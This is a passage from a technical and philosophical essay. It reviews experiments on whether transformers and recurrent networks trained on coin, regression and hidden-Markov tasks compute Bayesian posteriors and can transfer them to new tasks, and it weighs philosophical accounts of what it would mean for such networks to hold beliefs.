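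A direct test of the unresolved question, whether the network updates its previous belief, would insert a new belief, give the network a few more tokens, and check whether its predictions follow those of a Bayesian who started from the inserted belief. A negative result would be hard to interpret in a transformer, because later positions can still access the original tokens but can't access the final layer of an earlier position. The inserted belief might therefore have no effect because the network recalculates its belief from the tokens each time.

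### Wind tunnels with exact posteriors

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) studies this question using "Bayesian wind tunnels", tasks where the exact posterior is known and there are too many possible cases for a network to memorise.

In the bijection task, a program secretly pairs each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs, which it can do in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways. After the transformer has seen three pairs, the output for a new input is equally likely to be any of the 17 that remain. In the other main task, each sequence comes from a new hidden Markov model with five states, and a header encodes the model's probabilities.

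Small transformers with about 2.7 million weights came very close to the exact answers, with an average divergence of 8.2 × 10⁻⁴ nats for new inputs in the bijection task and 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ nats in the hidden Markov task. These errors are about the same size as those of Mikulik and colleagues' recurrent network on coins. The paper is inconsistent about the target of the hidden Markov task, describing it once as the next observation and elsewhere as the posterior over hidden states. If it was the posterior, the network was explicitly trained to output a belief state, so finding one in the output is less surprising.

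Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of 20 steps and then tested it on longer ones. They measured the average error in entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a prediction. The transformer's error was 0.000075 bits over 20 steps, 0.0125 over 30 and 0.0288 over 50. An MLP of similar size, which received the whole input at once, had an error of about 0.4 bits at both 20 and 50 steps.

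They take the lack of a jump in error after step 20 as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position. The result counts against a calculation that works only up to step 20. But the average error over 30 steps was already more than 160 times the error over 20, and their nine-layer transformer can't update a belief one position at a time through 50 positions. It could instead combine observations in groups. Each observation acts on the belief as a matrix, apart from rescaling, so a network could multiply neighbouring matrices in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, covering 50 observations in six rounds. The accuracy over longer sequences doesn't show which of these methods, if either, the network uses.

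### What the internal evidence adds

Agarwal and colleagues say their Bayesian claim is about "the input-output function the transformer computes". The divergences and the tests on longer sequences support this claim without any evidence from inside the network. So does a test in which renaming the hidden states did not change accuracy.

In the bijection task, removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than the others. In the hidden Markov task, a version trained without attention in the top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits over 20 steps, but 0.56 over 30 and 1.79 over 50. The largest possible entropy for five outcomes is 2.32 bits. These results show which parts the calculation needs but don't identify the calculation, because removing a necessary part would damage any algorithm.

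In the bijection network, the vectors that attention uses to find each input were nearly perpendicular to one another, which would help the network look up inputs separately. Late in training, the outputs of attention lay along a curve ordered by the entropy of the posterior. But when every input is new, the entropy depends only on the number of pairs so far, so the curve could equally represent that number.

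Their linear probes also predicted entropy, not the posterior. The beliefs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) have the same entropy but assign the highest probability to different states. A probe could therefore recover how uncertain a network was without showing which states it was uncertain between. Shai and colleagues' maps to whole belief states provide more specific evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared four kinds of network. Mamba is a recurrent network whose updates depend on the input more flexibly than an LSTM's. In associative recall, the network receives a list of pairs and then has to give the partner of one item.

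| Network | Bijection, entropy error in bits | Hidden Markov, entropy error in bits | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | no better than chance |

They explain the pattern with three abilities: accumulating evidence about something fixed, carrying a belief forward as the hidden state changes, and retrieving stored items by content. In their account, transformers have all three, Mamba lacks full retrieval, LSTMs can only accumulate evidence, and MLPs have none.

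The comparison is mostly behavioural, and it depends heavily on training. The transformer in the table had an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov task, about 650 times that of their best transformer, though the two were almost the same size. An LSTM might improve as much with better settings. Shai and colleagues also cite work that found belief-state geometry in recurrent networks trained on Mess3 and RRXOR. Predicting these processes requires carrying a belief forward, although each network had only one process to learn. Agarwal and colleagues limit the LSTM result to their training procedure.

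### Choosing between kinds of rule

A sequel, *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, July 2026), tests whether a transformer can also infer what kind of rule produced its data. In one task, the program either adds a fixed number to each input, wrapping round after 15, or randomly pairs each of the 16 inputs with a different output. The two kinds of rule are equally likely. Suppose the transformer sees 3 → 7 and 5 → 9, which both fit "add 4". After the first pair, the second was certain under an addition rule but had a 1 in 15 chance under random pairing, so the posterior probability of an addition rule is 15/16.

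For the input 10, a Bayesian then gives the output 14 a probability of

15/16 + (1/16 × 1/14) = 0.942.

Dalal and colleagues invert this formula to calculate an "implicit class posterior" from the transformer's output. If the transformer gives 14 a probability of 0.942, its implicit posterior is 15/16. This is a useful measure of behaviour, but the number would be the same even if the network had no internal variable for the kind of rule.

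The results varied greatly with the type of rule and the symbols:

| Alternative to random pairing | Entropy error with ordinary numbers | Entropy error with symbols relabelled in every sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed number | 0.12 bits | 1.28 bits |
| Swap inputs in pairs (if 3 → 7, then 7 → 3) | 0.011 bits | 0.009 bits |
| Multiply and then add | 1.11 bits | not reported |

An ideal Bayesian who knows what the symbols mean predicts equally well after they are relabelled. In the addition task, a header supplied those meanings, but the networks still failed, even with 316 million weights instead of 2.8 million. The error fell to 0.009 bits when the symbols were arbitrary but kept the same meaning in every sequence. Training therefore seems to have produced arithmetic tied to particular symbols, not a general method that could use the header.

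We can learn more about the calculation from these failures than from the successes. Attention can easily handle swapping in pairs by checking whether the current input appeared earlier as an output and then copying its partner. Dalal and colleagues suggest that the network does this, but they leave looking for an attention head that does it, and probing for the kind of rule, to future work. If they are right, a copying rule with well-calibrated confidence would describe the mechanism better than a general comparison of hypotheses, though the outputs would be just as Bayesian.

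### Ridge regression and gradient descent

Researchers have proposed that networks which learn numerical functions from examples perform Bayesian inference, ridge regression or gradient descent. Dalal and colleagues cite work by von Oswald and colleagues showing that a layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention, can carry out one step of gradient descent on squared error.

In Raventós and colleagues' regression task, where y = w·x plus noise, these descriptions can give identical predictions. The noise is normal with variance σ², and the prior for each weight is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of w is proportional to

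exp(−Σ(y − w·x)²/2σ²) × exp(−|w|²/2),

where the sum runs over the examples and |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. To find the peak, we take the logarithm and multiply by −2σ². The most probable w is the one that minimises

Σ(y − w·x)² + σ²|w|².

This is ridge regression with a penalty of σ². The expression is quadratic in w, so the posterior is normal and its mean is at its peak. Ridge regression therefore gives exactly the posterior mean. If the prior variance were τ² instead of 1, the penalty would be σ²/τ².

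For example, suppose there is a single weight w, with σ² = 0.25, and the examples are x = 1, y = 1 and x = 2, y = 1.5. The sum of x² is 5 and the sum of xy is 4, so both methods estimate w as 4/(5 + 0.25) = 0.762. For a new input of 3, both predict 2.286.

Gradient descent can reach the same number in steps. Starting from w = 0, with a step size of 0.1 on half the ridge expression, it gives 0.4, then 0.59, then 0.68, and eventually 0.762. Without the penalty, four steps give 0.75, because stopping early also keeps the weight small. Comparing point predictions therefore can't distinguish Bayesian inference here from ridge regression, or from gradient descent run to convergence on the ridge expression.

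Predictions of the whole distribution provide more information than point predictions. In the example, the Bayesian's posterior for w has a variance of 0.25/5.25 = 0.048, so for an input of 3 the predicted output has a variance of 9 × 0.048 + 0.25 = 0.68. Ridge regression gives only the mean, 2.286. Agarwal and colleagues tested predicted distributions on a task with three weights and six examples. Their transformer was within 0.034 nats of the exact Bayesian distribution, compared with 0.22 for an MLP. The transformer must therefore compute more than a ridge estimate, but it could do so by combining ridge regression with a formula for the variance, which is the standard Bayesian solution.

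Changing the prior can make the Bayesian prediction differ from ridge regression. Suppose the weight w is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, the noise variance is 1, and the only example is x = 1, y = 0.5. The posterior mean of w is 0.46, while ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives 0.25. If a network trained on such tasks gave 0.46, it would match the Bayesian prediction for its task distribution, which would rule out ridge regression as a general description of what such networks learn. It wouldn't show how they compute the answer, and a different network trained with normal priors might still use gradient descent.

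Researchers need to look at a network's intermediate steps to identify the procedure it uses. If each layer performs a step of gradient descent, the estimates in successive layers should follow a path such as 0.4, 0.59, 0.68. If the network solves for the weights directly, it should represent the sums of x² and xy somewhere. Finding these quantities with a linear map would suggest that the network uses them, but changing them and checking whether its predictions change accordingly would be a better test.

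In the example, the Bayesian estimate uses a total of 5.25, the sum of x² plus the penalty. A third example with x = 1 and y = 2 raises the estimate from 0.762 to 0.960. If researchers could double the stored total to 10.5 without changing the estimate, the same example should raise it only to 0.870 in a network that keeps a running posterior. A network that runs gradient descent afresh on all the examples has no such total to change, and would still give 0.960.

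## Do agents that behave alike in training come apart on new tasks?

An agent that computes a posterior over a coin's bias can still use it when the task changes. It can combine the posterior with new payoffs, adjust it for a new prior, or use it to plan over a longer run of choices. An agent that has learned a rule mapping histories directly to actions may do well only on the original task. The two agents can therefore behave identically throughout training and differ as soon as the task changes.

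### When the payoffs change

In the earlier game of guessing each toss, a correct guess scores 1 and the prior is uniform. One agent keeps separate counts of heads and tails. Another keeps only the number of heads minus the number of tails, and guesses whichever side is ahead. Both are Bayes-optimal, and if they break ties in the same way, they make the same guess after every history.

Now a correct guess of tails pays 2, while a correct guess of heads still pays 1. Heads is the better guess only if its probability p is greater than 2(1−p), which means p must be above 2/3.

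| Tosses so far | Lead | Probability of heads | Expected pay, heads | Expected pay, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two heads | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| five heads, three tails | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The agent with both counts has enough information to guess heads in the first case and tails in the second. The agent with only the lead is in the same state in both cases, so no new rule for choosing could make it guess correctly in both.

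A new prior causes a similar problem. After heads, tails, heads, the first agent's state is (3,2). If we tell it that the coins now come from Beta(1,5), it can change its state to (3,6) and its probability of heads from 3/5 to 1/3. An agent that had stored only the 3/5 couldn't do this. An agent that had stored only its choice of arm couldn't adjust to a longer horizon either, because the best first arm in the earlier bandit depended on how many pulls were left.

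An agent can also fail when it has the right information. Suppose a network keeps both counts, but its weights are fixed and it has no input for the payoffs. When the payoffs change, it will go on guessing the side that is ahead. To test such a network, researchers have to attach a new output stage or train it further, so the result depends partly on what they added.

### The Bayesian transfer test

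Psychologists faced this problem when studying perception, where people often combine noisy cues in nearly the ideal proportions. Maloney and Mamassian (2009), in *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, argue that near-ideal performance is a necessary but weak test of whether people use Bayesian decision theory, which combines a prior, evidence and payoffs to choose an action. They show that a process that barely resembles the theory can also combine cues almost optimally. Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, describe this process as a learner that uses feedback to build a separate look-up table for each combination of prior and noise level.

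Maloney and Mamassian therefore proposed testing for transfer. As Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, explain, the question is whether a system can store and retrieve priors, likelihoods and payoffs independently of one another. (A likelihood is the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis.) For coins, a test might go like this:

1. Train the agent on white coins, with a uniform prior and 1 point for any correct guess.
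2. Train it on black coins, with a Beta(1,5) prior, 3 points for a correct guess of heads and 1 for tails.
3. Tell it that black coins now pay 1 point for any correct guess, and test it without further training.

After heads, tails, heads, the best guess for a white coin is heads, which has a probability of 0.6. For a black coin in step 2, heads has a probability of only 1/3, but a correct guess of heads earns 3 points, so heads is still the best guess, with an expected score of 1 compared with 2/3 for tails. In step 3, the best guess is tails. A Bayesian agent would guess tails at the first opportunity by combining the black coins' prior with the white coins' payoffs, while a learner with one table for each training condition would have heads in both tables.

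The first responses to a new task matter most, because a table-builder could also learn the right answer from enough feedback. Maloney and Zhang cite an experiment by Hudson, Maloney and Landy in which people practised reaching for a target in a set time, then faced new payoffs, such as 5 points for arriving in one time window and a loss of 15 for arriving in another. Their timing was close to optimal and showed no obvious trend of learning. A simulated trial-and-error learner had similar average times, but its successive reaches were correlated in a way that people's weren't.

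The agents should also match in training, which Kuo and colleagues' agents did not do on the moving tiger and the oracle bandit. Testing on longer sequences of the same task, as in the wind tunnels, doesn't show whether an agent can recombine the prior and the loss, because both stay the same.

### Reusing a trained layer

In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2016) trained small networks on nine tasks from perception research. After each trial, the networks received only the true answer, not a probability. In the cue-combination task, a network estimates a position from two noisy signals. The loss is squared error, so the best output is the posterior mean, and the network is not rewarded for reporting its uncertainty.

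Orhan and Ma tested whether the hidden layer nevertheless kept the width of the posterior by freezing it and connecting it to a larger network that also received a third signal. They then trained only the remaining weights to combine all three signals. This requires the width, because it determines how much weight the estimate from the first two signals should get. If the third signal has a variance of 1, that estimate should get a weight of 1/2 when its own variance is 1, but only 1/5 when its variance is 4. The combined networks came close to optimal, even when the frozen layer had been trained on a different task, converting between coordinate systems.

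So the layer had kept most of the information about the width, although its original task didn't require it. But it might only have passed on enough of its input for the width to be computed with the new weights, much as an untrained recurrent network can preserve a record of its history. Orhan and Ma found that networks with random hidden layers performed much worse for their size, but they made that comparison on the original tasks, not on the task with three signals.

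They also ran what they call a limited test of Bayesian transfer. In one version, they trained a network on 50 examples in which both signals were equally reliable, then tested it with one signal up to five times as strong as the other. Its error was only 10.9% above the optimum, and it correctly gave more weight to the stronger signal.

This is impressive for 50 examples, but a network could pass simply by pooling the activity from both signals. In these tasks a more reliable signal produces more activity, so pooling automatically favours it. Orhan and Ma attribute the success partly to the optimal rule, which doesn't change when both signals become stronger together, and partly to the networks' inductive biases, meaning how they tend to behave outside the training data.

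### What a network learns easily

Inductive biases can themselves be a test. If training has organised a network around certain states, it should quickly learn new tasks that depend on those states. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a procedure on this idea. When there are finitely many states, it works as follows:

1. Assign each state a 0 or a 1 at random.
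2. Fine-tune the network, meaning train it further, on a few sequences labelled with the values of their states.
3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random assignments.

If the states were counts of heads and tails, a network that had learned to output 1 for heads-tails-heads should also output 1 for tails-heads-heads. One score measures how consistently the network makes the same prediction for sequences in the same state, and the other measures how well it separates sequences in different states. A perfect score is 1, and an uninformative network scores 0.

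Vafa and colleagues first trained networks to predict the next move in two settings, a walker on a line of five positions and the board game Othello, where the state is the board. The networks' top predictions were always legal for the walker and legal about 90% of the time in Othello.

| Network | Line, same state | Line, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
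| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |

On the line task, the LSTM and the transformer were equally good at choosing legal moves, but they extrapolated very differently on new tasks. In Othello, training on moves did not improve the transformer's first score, and it lowered the second. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves alike.

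Such boards can still lead to different moves later, so a player needs to tell them apart. The transformer has the information to do this because its input contains the whole game. The failure is in what it learns from a few examples, and resembles that of the agent that has both counts but can't use them for new payoffs.

In their best-known test, a transformer with 109 million weights predicted the positions of planets in simulated solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity and searched for formulas that fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical, and three didn't include the distance between planet and sun. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

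That comparison is a little unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the orbit, so the transformer had little opportunity to learn it from positions. But this can't explain why distance was missing, because the positions determine distance.

These results are only indirect evidence about meta-learned agents. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the procedure measures what a network tends to learn next rather than what a fixed network represents after a given history. In the line and Othello tasks, the moves also determine the state, so there is no posterior to represent. Researchers could run the same test using the belief states of a hidden Markov model instead of boards.

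### Making the prior an input

A transformer trained on one task distribution has its prior built into its weights. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, instead supply the prior through data in the input. Each input starts with 20 datasets from tasks that share a prior, followed by a few examples of the target task. Changing those datasets should change the prior without changing the weights.

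A network could misuse those datasets by treating them as if they came from the target task. Suppose 20 earlier coins were each tossed 50 times, and half of the coins landed heads about 80% of the time and the other half about 20%. A new coin then gives three heads in a row. Pooling all the tosses gives a probability of heads of about 0.50. A Bayesian would conclude that the new coin is almost certainly the 80% kind and predict heads with probability of about 0.79.

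Zhu and colleagues tested for this in regression tasks with eight hidden weights. They kept five target examples fixed and varied the earlier datasets. The transformer's predictions were much closer to those of a Bayesian model given the correct prior than to those of one that pooled the data. When the prior came from the range used in training, the transformer nearly matched a slow numerical method given the same datasets and the correct form of the model.

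This is less like transfer than it appears, because the network trained on many priors, each with its own datasets. The proof from average loss therefore also applies to the distribution over priors. The optimal predictor infers the prior from the earlier datasets and then the task from the target examples. Responding correctly to a prior from the training range is thus behaviour on the training distribution, and a large enough look-up table could do it too.

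Priors outside that range are a better test. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues varied how often the prior produced extreme tasks. A transformer trained only on priors close to the normal distribution still worked when extreme tasks were moderately more common, but failed when they were so common that the prior had no well-defined mean. The numerical Bayesian method, restricted to the same training range, failed on almost the same priors.

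Real temperature data gave a less favourable result. When training covered all of 2019, adding two related datasets improved the log loss on new examples from −2.02 to −2.33. (Lower is better, and the loss can be negative for continuous quantities.) When Zhu and colleagues trained the network on the first half of the year and tested it on the second, adding the datasets worsened the loss from −0.39 to 7.13. They suggest that the network had relied on correlations that held only in the first half. A version that ignored the order of the earlier datasets did much better, with a loss of −0.20, though it also did slightly worse with the added datasets than without them.

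### Comparing choices with decoded beliefs

Researchers can also do the recombining themselves, by reading a belief out of a network and calculating what an ideal agent with that belief would choose. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues did this with language models that recommend flights.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2 9B on a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and then sees which one the user prefers. The user has a fixed hidden weight for each feature, and a Bayesian assistant infers these weights from the user's choices. The version fine-tuned on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed with them 84% of the time, compared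 with 69% for the version fine-tuned on the user's true choices.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear maps to recover the assistant's beliefs from each model's activations. They then gave the recovered beliefs to an exact procedure that calculates the expected value of each flight:

| Fine-tuned on | Model's own agreement with the assistant | Exact choice from decoded beliefs | Agreement after inserting a belief |
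|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian recommendations | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| User's true choices | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

The first model gained almost nothing from the exact procedure, so it was already choosing about as well as its decoded beliefs allowed. The second gained 0.09, which suggests that it had information about the user that it didn't fully use. But part of that gain could come from the model misreading the options, because a language model has to get the flights' features from text, while the exact procedure reads them perfectly.

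The last column comes from a more direct test, in which the researchers inserted activations typical of a particular preference and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should. The second model's score was close to chance. Giving it the first model's beliefs raised the score only to 0.61, so the two models seem to differ in how they use beliefs as well as in the beliefs themselves.

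All these tests kept the original goal of recommending the flight the user would like best. Tsvilodub and colleagues could test for transfer by asking for the flight the user would like least. The posterior over preferences would be the same, and only the last step of the calculation would change.

### People also fail to transfer

One objection to all of these tests is that failure on an unfamiliar task shows poor generalisation, not a lack of belief. People also fail on unfamiliar tasks. In the first experiment by Kiryakova and colleagues, 26 participants looked for one of two hidden octopuses, using its usual location and a cloud of eight dots. After three blocks of trials, the researchers introduced more widely scattered dots. For the octopus with the more predictable location, the ideal weight on the centre of the dots falls from 0.47 to 0.18 when the dots are more scattered, but participants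 didn't significantly reduce the weight they gave it. Participants in another experiment did reduce it after being told that the two octopuses' locations differed in spread, but by much less than they should have.

The first group presumably had some beliefs about where the octopus was. Performance also varies from task to task. Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, switched people between different pairs of priors and payoffs that called for the same best policy. After a switch, people who track the prior and payoffs have something to relearn, but people who have learned only the policy do not. The results supported the Bayesian account for judging time intervals but not for adapting to rotated visual feedback.

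The objection is right that a single failure can't rule out belief, but the transfer test was designed to test the narrower claim that behaviour in a given task comes from a prior, a likelihood and payoffs that the system can recombine. A failure is evidence against that claim for both people and networks, provided the agent had a way of learning what had changed.

Researchers can also separate wrong beliefs from failed transfer. Maloney and Zhang describe "imperfectly optimal observers", who follow the Bayesian calculation with an incorrect prior or likelihood. In *Are we really Bayesian?*, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024) used this idea to score participants. They estimated each participant's own prior and likelihood, predicted from these how much the participant should change the weight on a new cue, and divided the actual change by the predicted one. If a participant's prior and likelihood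 imply that the weight should fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and it falls to 0.65, the score is 0.5. A participant whose prior or likelihood is wrong can still score 1 by using them consistently.

Participants averaged 0.59 when they learned two priors one after the other and 0.46 when they learned them together, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both scores were clearly above 0 and below 1, so people transferred some of what they had learned. In a second experiment, they did better with noise levels between those they had practised than with levels outside that range.

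Researchers could score networks in the same way, by estimating a network's implied prior on familiar tasks and checking whether its errors on new ones follow from it. By this standard, the failures of Zhu and colleagues' transformer on extreme priors are fairly mild, because a Bayesian with the same training range fails in almost the same places. The planetary transformer's failures are more serious, because a mistaken belief about gravity should give the same wrong law for every sample of solar systems, but its predictions gave five different laws.

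## Which equivalence supports the claim that an agent holds beliefs?

Transfer tests can show whether an agent recombines a prior, a likelihood and payoffs. Whether it must do this to have beliefs depends on what a belief is, which philosophers dispute. Some accounts identify belief with patterns in what a system does and feels, while others identify it with whatever inside the system causes those patterns. Moore (2023) explains in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* that Eric Schwitzgebel calls the first kind of account "superficial" and the second "deep", and describes his own as superficial.

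Matching outputs do not settle whether an agent holds beliefs under superficial accounts of belief, because the outputs in a coin task are a very small part of what a believer does. Matching states do not settle the question under deep accounts either, because those accounts require much that such a match leaves out.

### Belief as what best predicts behaviour

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) explains belief through a method of prediction called the intentional strategy. We treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, a believer is any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" in this way, and its beliefs are those that the most predictive interpretation attributes to it.

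This standard excludes objects whose behaviour we can predict just as well without attributing beliefs to them. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. We could describe it as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew that it would, and we chose the beliefs to fit.

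Dennett also answers Robert Nozick's objection that Martians who could predict every particle in our bodies would not need to attribute beliefs to us. He replies that they would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements, and the market will respond the same way to all of them.

The case for attributing beliefs is stronger for the coin machines than for the lectern, because a single Bayesian formula predicts the output of all 2,097,151 rows of the lookup table. Like the Martians, someone who read the rows one at a time could predict the outputs without the formula, but would miss that rows with equal counts give equal predictions. The recorder and the counter produce the same pattern, and the trained LSTM very nearly does, so on Dennett's view the case for attributing beliefs is about equally strong for all four.

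This is a weak claim, though. Dennett points out that a thermostat's control mechanism could equally regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are barely about rooms or boilers. The counter would likewise make the same transitions if its inputs were wet and dry days. Dennett says that to give the thermostat beliefs about a particular room, we would have to add several ways to measure the temperature and more ways to respond to it, until hardly any other environment would suit it. These additions would also make its internal organisation far more complex. Dennett's account therefore constrains the internal organisation of a believer only if the believer is versatile, and none of the coin machines is versatile.

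### Belief as a cluster of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, holds that to believe something is to match a stereotype of dispositions. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to say so, to look there when thirsty, to feel surprised if the beer is gone, and to conclude that there is something in the fridge. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for the belief. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we know all of a person's dispositions, there is no further question about what the person believes.

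The stereotype for believing that a coin slightly favours heads includes accepting even odds on heads, feeling some surprise at a long run of tails, and concluding that the coin doesn't have two tails. A coin predictor outputs a probability after each toss and does nothing else. Behavioural equivalence therefore shows that the predictor shares a few dispositions with the Bayes-optimal agent. But that agent also fits the stereotype poorly and doesn't have beliefs, so a network can't acquire them by matching it.

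Schwitzgebel allows excuses. If Joe has beer but a gunman is stopping him from offering it, his failure to offer it doesn't count against his belief, because he would behave normally once the gunman left. The same might be true of a predictor that has no way to place a bet. We can check by adding a betting stage. If the predictor's existing state then supports sensible bets at many different odds, the missing output was the only obstacle. Transfer tests are therefore evidence even on this superficial account.

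Partial success would make the network an in-between case of belief. Schwitzgebel's example is an old telephone number that he can recall only with a prompt. With the right prompt he may be quite certain of the number, so in-between belief differs from moderate confidence. Similarly, a network could assign heads a probability of 0.6 and use it under some payoffs but not others.

The account also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as feeling surprise. High log loss on an unexpected toss is not evidence of such a feeling, even though it is sometimes called surprise.

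### Functional roles and stored representations

For functionalists, a state is a belief because of its causal role, meaning what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. The counter's state (3,2) results from two heads and a tail, produces a prediction of 0.6, and turns into (4,2) after another head. If two machines simulate each other, their corresponding states share this kind of role. But a belief also combines with different desires to produce different actions, and a coin predictor's states never do this because it has one fixed task.

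According to Schwitzgebel, most philosophers of mind, including Jerry Fodor, think that believing something requires a representation in the mind. On Fodor's view, the representation is a symbol in a language-like code. Its meaning is what the person believes, and the mind processes it according to its form. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a "psychofunctional, representational theory of belief", which combines stored representations with a causal role that psychology can discover.

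Before looking for a representation in an agent, we have to decide what it should represent. After heads, tails, heads, an agent might represent that the next toss has a 0.6 chance of being heads, that the bias follows Beta(3,2), or that there have been two heads and a tail. The lookup table has 0.6 written in a row. The recorder stores the tosses and the counter stores the counts, so both must calculate 0.6. If believing something only required storing a symbol for it, the lookup table would have the best claim to a belief about the next toss.

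That seems wrong, because changing the stored number affects the two machines differently. If we overwrite the 0.6 in the table with 0.5, the table outputs 0.5 once, but after another head it outputs 0.667, as it would have without the change. The running-average machine stores its current prediction and the number of tosses, so the same change lowers its prediction after another head from 0.667 to 0.583 and alters every later prediction too. The table only outputs its 0.6, while the running-average machine also uses it in later calculations, which a representationalist can reasonably require of a belief.

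### Lookup tables and levels of description

Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would talk like an intelligent person, but Block argues that it would have no intelligence of its own, because its programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the replies. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends on how the system produces it. If the same is true of belief, behaving like a Bayes-optimal agent can't be enough to show that a meta-learned agent holds beliefs.

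A lookup table for 20 coin tosses would have two million rows and fit easily on a phone, so its size doesn't rule it out. Size is a common objection to a table for conversation, which would be impossibly large, so any real system that converses well must work in some other way.

Block's complaint need not apply to meta-learned networks, even though training does most of the computation in advance. The prediction networks of Mikulik and colleagues, for example, had only about 10,000 weights, by a rough count from their layer sizes, which is too few to store a separate answer for each of two million histories. They must have used regularities in the task, although the weight count doesn't show which ones or how.

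David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) separates three levels for describing such a system: what it computes and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries them out. Mikulik and colleagues cite Marr and place their comparison at the "computational level", the first of the three. Behavioural equivalence belongs at that level, but a test that compares internal states is partly about representation.

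Zenon Pylyshyn's *Computation and Cognition* (1984) calls two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. Two-way simulation falls in between. The counter and the running-average machine, for example, simulate each other but do different arithmetic. Response times can be evidence of which algorithm a system uses. A recorder that counts through its list would slow down as the list grew, while the counter would not.

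Belief probably doesn't require strong equivalence. Two people can both believe that a coin favours heads even if one counted the outcomes and the other adjusted a running estimate.

### Are Bayesian models descriptions or instruments?

Cognitive scientists have a similar dispute about people, whose perception often fits Bayesian models well. Michael Rescorla, a realist about the best of these models, argues that their success is reason to think that perceptual systems really have states corresponding to priors and posteriors, and that these states help cause what we perceive. Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès treat the models as instruments for organising and predicting behaviour, and argue that a good fit doesn't show that the brain represents probabilities. Block similarly argues that a visual system could behave as if it represented probabilities without doing so.

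Behavioural equivalence is compatible with both realism and instrumentalism. Rescorla's case for realism relies partly on the effects of changing a prior. People usually assume that light comes from above when they judge shapes from shading. In one experiment he discusses, misleading touch feedback shifted this assumption, and the shift carried over to a different task, judging lightness. A realist can explain this as one altered prior affecting both tasks. An instrumentalist can describe both results with the same model, but had less reason to expect the shift to carry over.

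The equivalent test for a coin network has to use a new prior that extra tosses can't reproduce. Changing the prior from Beta(1,1) to Beta(1,5) has the same effect as showing the network four tails first, so even the lookup table could imitate the change by starting from the row for four tails. But if half of the coins have a bias of 0.2 and half have 0.9, no set of extra tosses can turn the uniform prior into the new one. After heads, tails, heads, the correct prediction would then be 0.70. The counter's state contains enough information to work this out, but its fixed rule would still give 0.6. So even the counter has no separate prior that we can replace, and a realist about its posterior would have to be more cautious about its prior.

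### A consistency condition for Bayesian readings

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask when we can consistently describe a physical system as if it were doing Bayesian inference. Their description consists of a model, which gives the probability φ(s|h) of each input s under each hypothesis h, and an interpretation map ψ, which assigns to each state y of the system a probability distribution over the hypotheses.

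Suppose the machine is deterministic, the true hypothesis doesn't change over time, and input s moves the machine from y to y′. The interpretation is consistent if, for every hypothesis h,

ψ(h|y) × φ(s|h) = P(s|y) × ψ(h|y′), with P(s|y) = Σ_h ψ(h|y) φ(s|h).

The left side is the prior times the likelihood, and the right side is the overall probability of the input times the distribution assigned to the new state. The equation therefore requires the new distribution to be the posterior given by Bayes' rule. If the input has zero probability under the interpretation, this posterior is undefined and the condition allows any distribution.

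For the counter, let ψ assign Beta(α,β) to the state (α,β), and let the probability of heads be θ. In state (3,2), the left side for heads is

12θ²(1−θ) × θ = 12θ³(1−θ).

The probability of heads is 3/5. Dividing by it gives 20θ³(1−θ), which is the density of Beta(4,2). The counter moves from (3,2) to (4,2), so the equation holds. The equation also holds for tails and in every other state.

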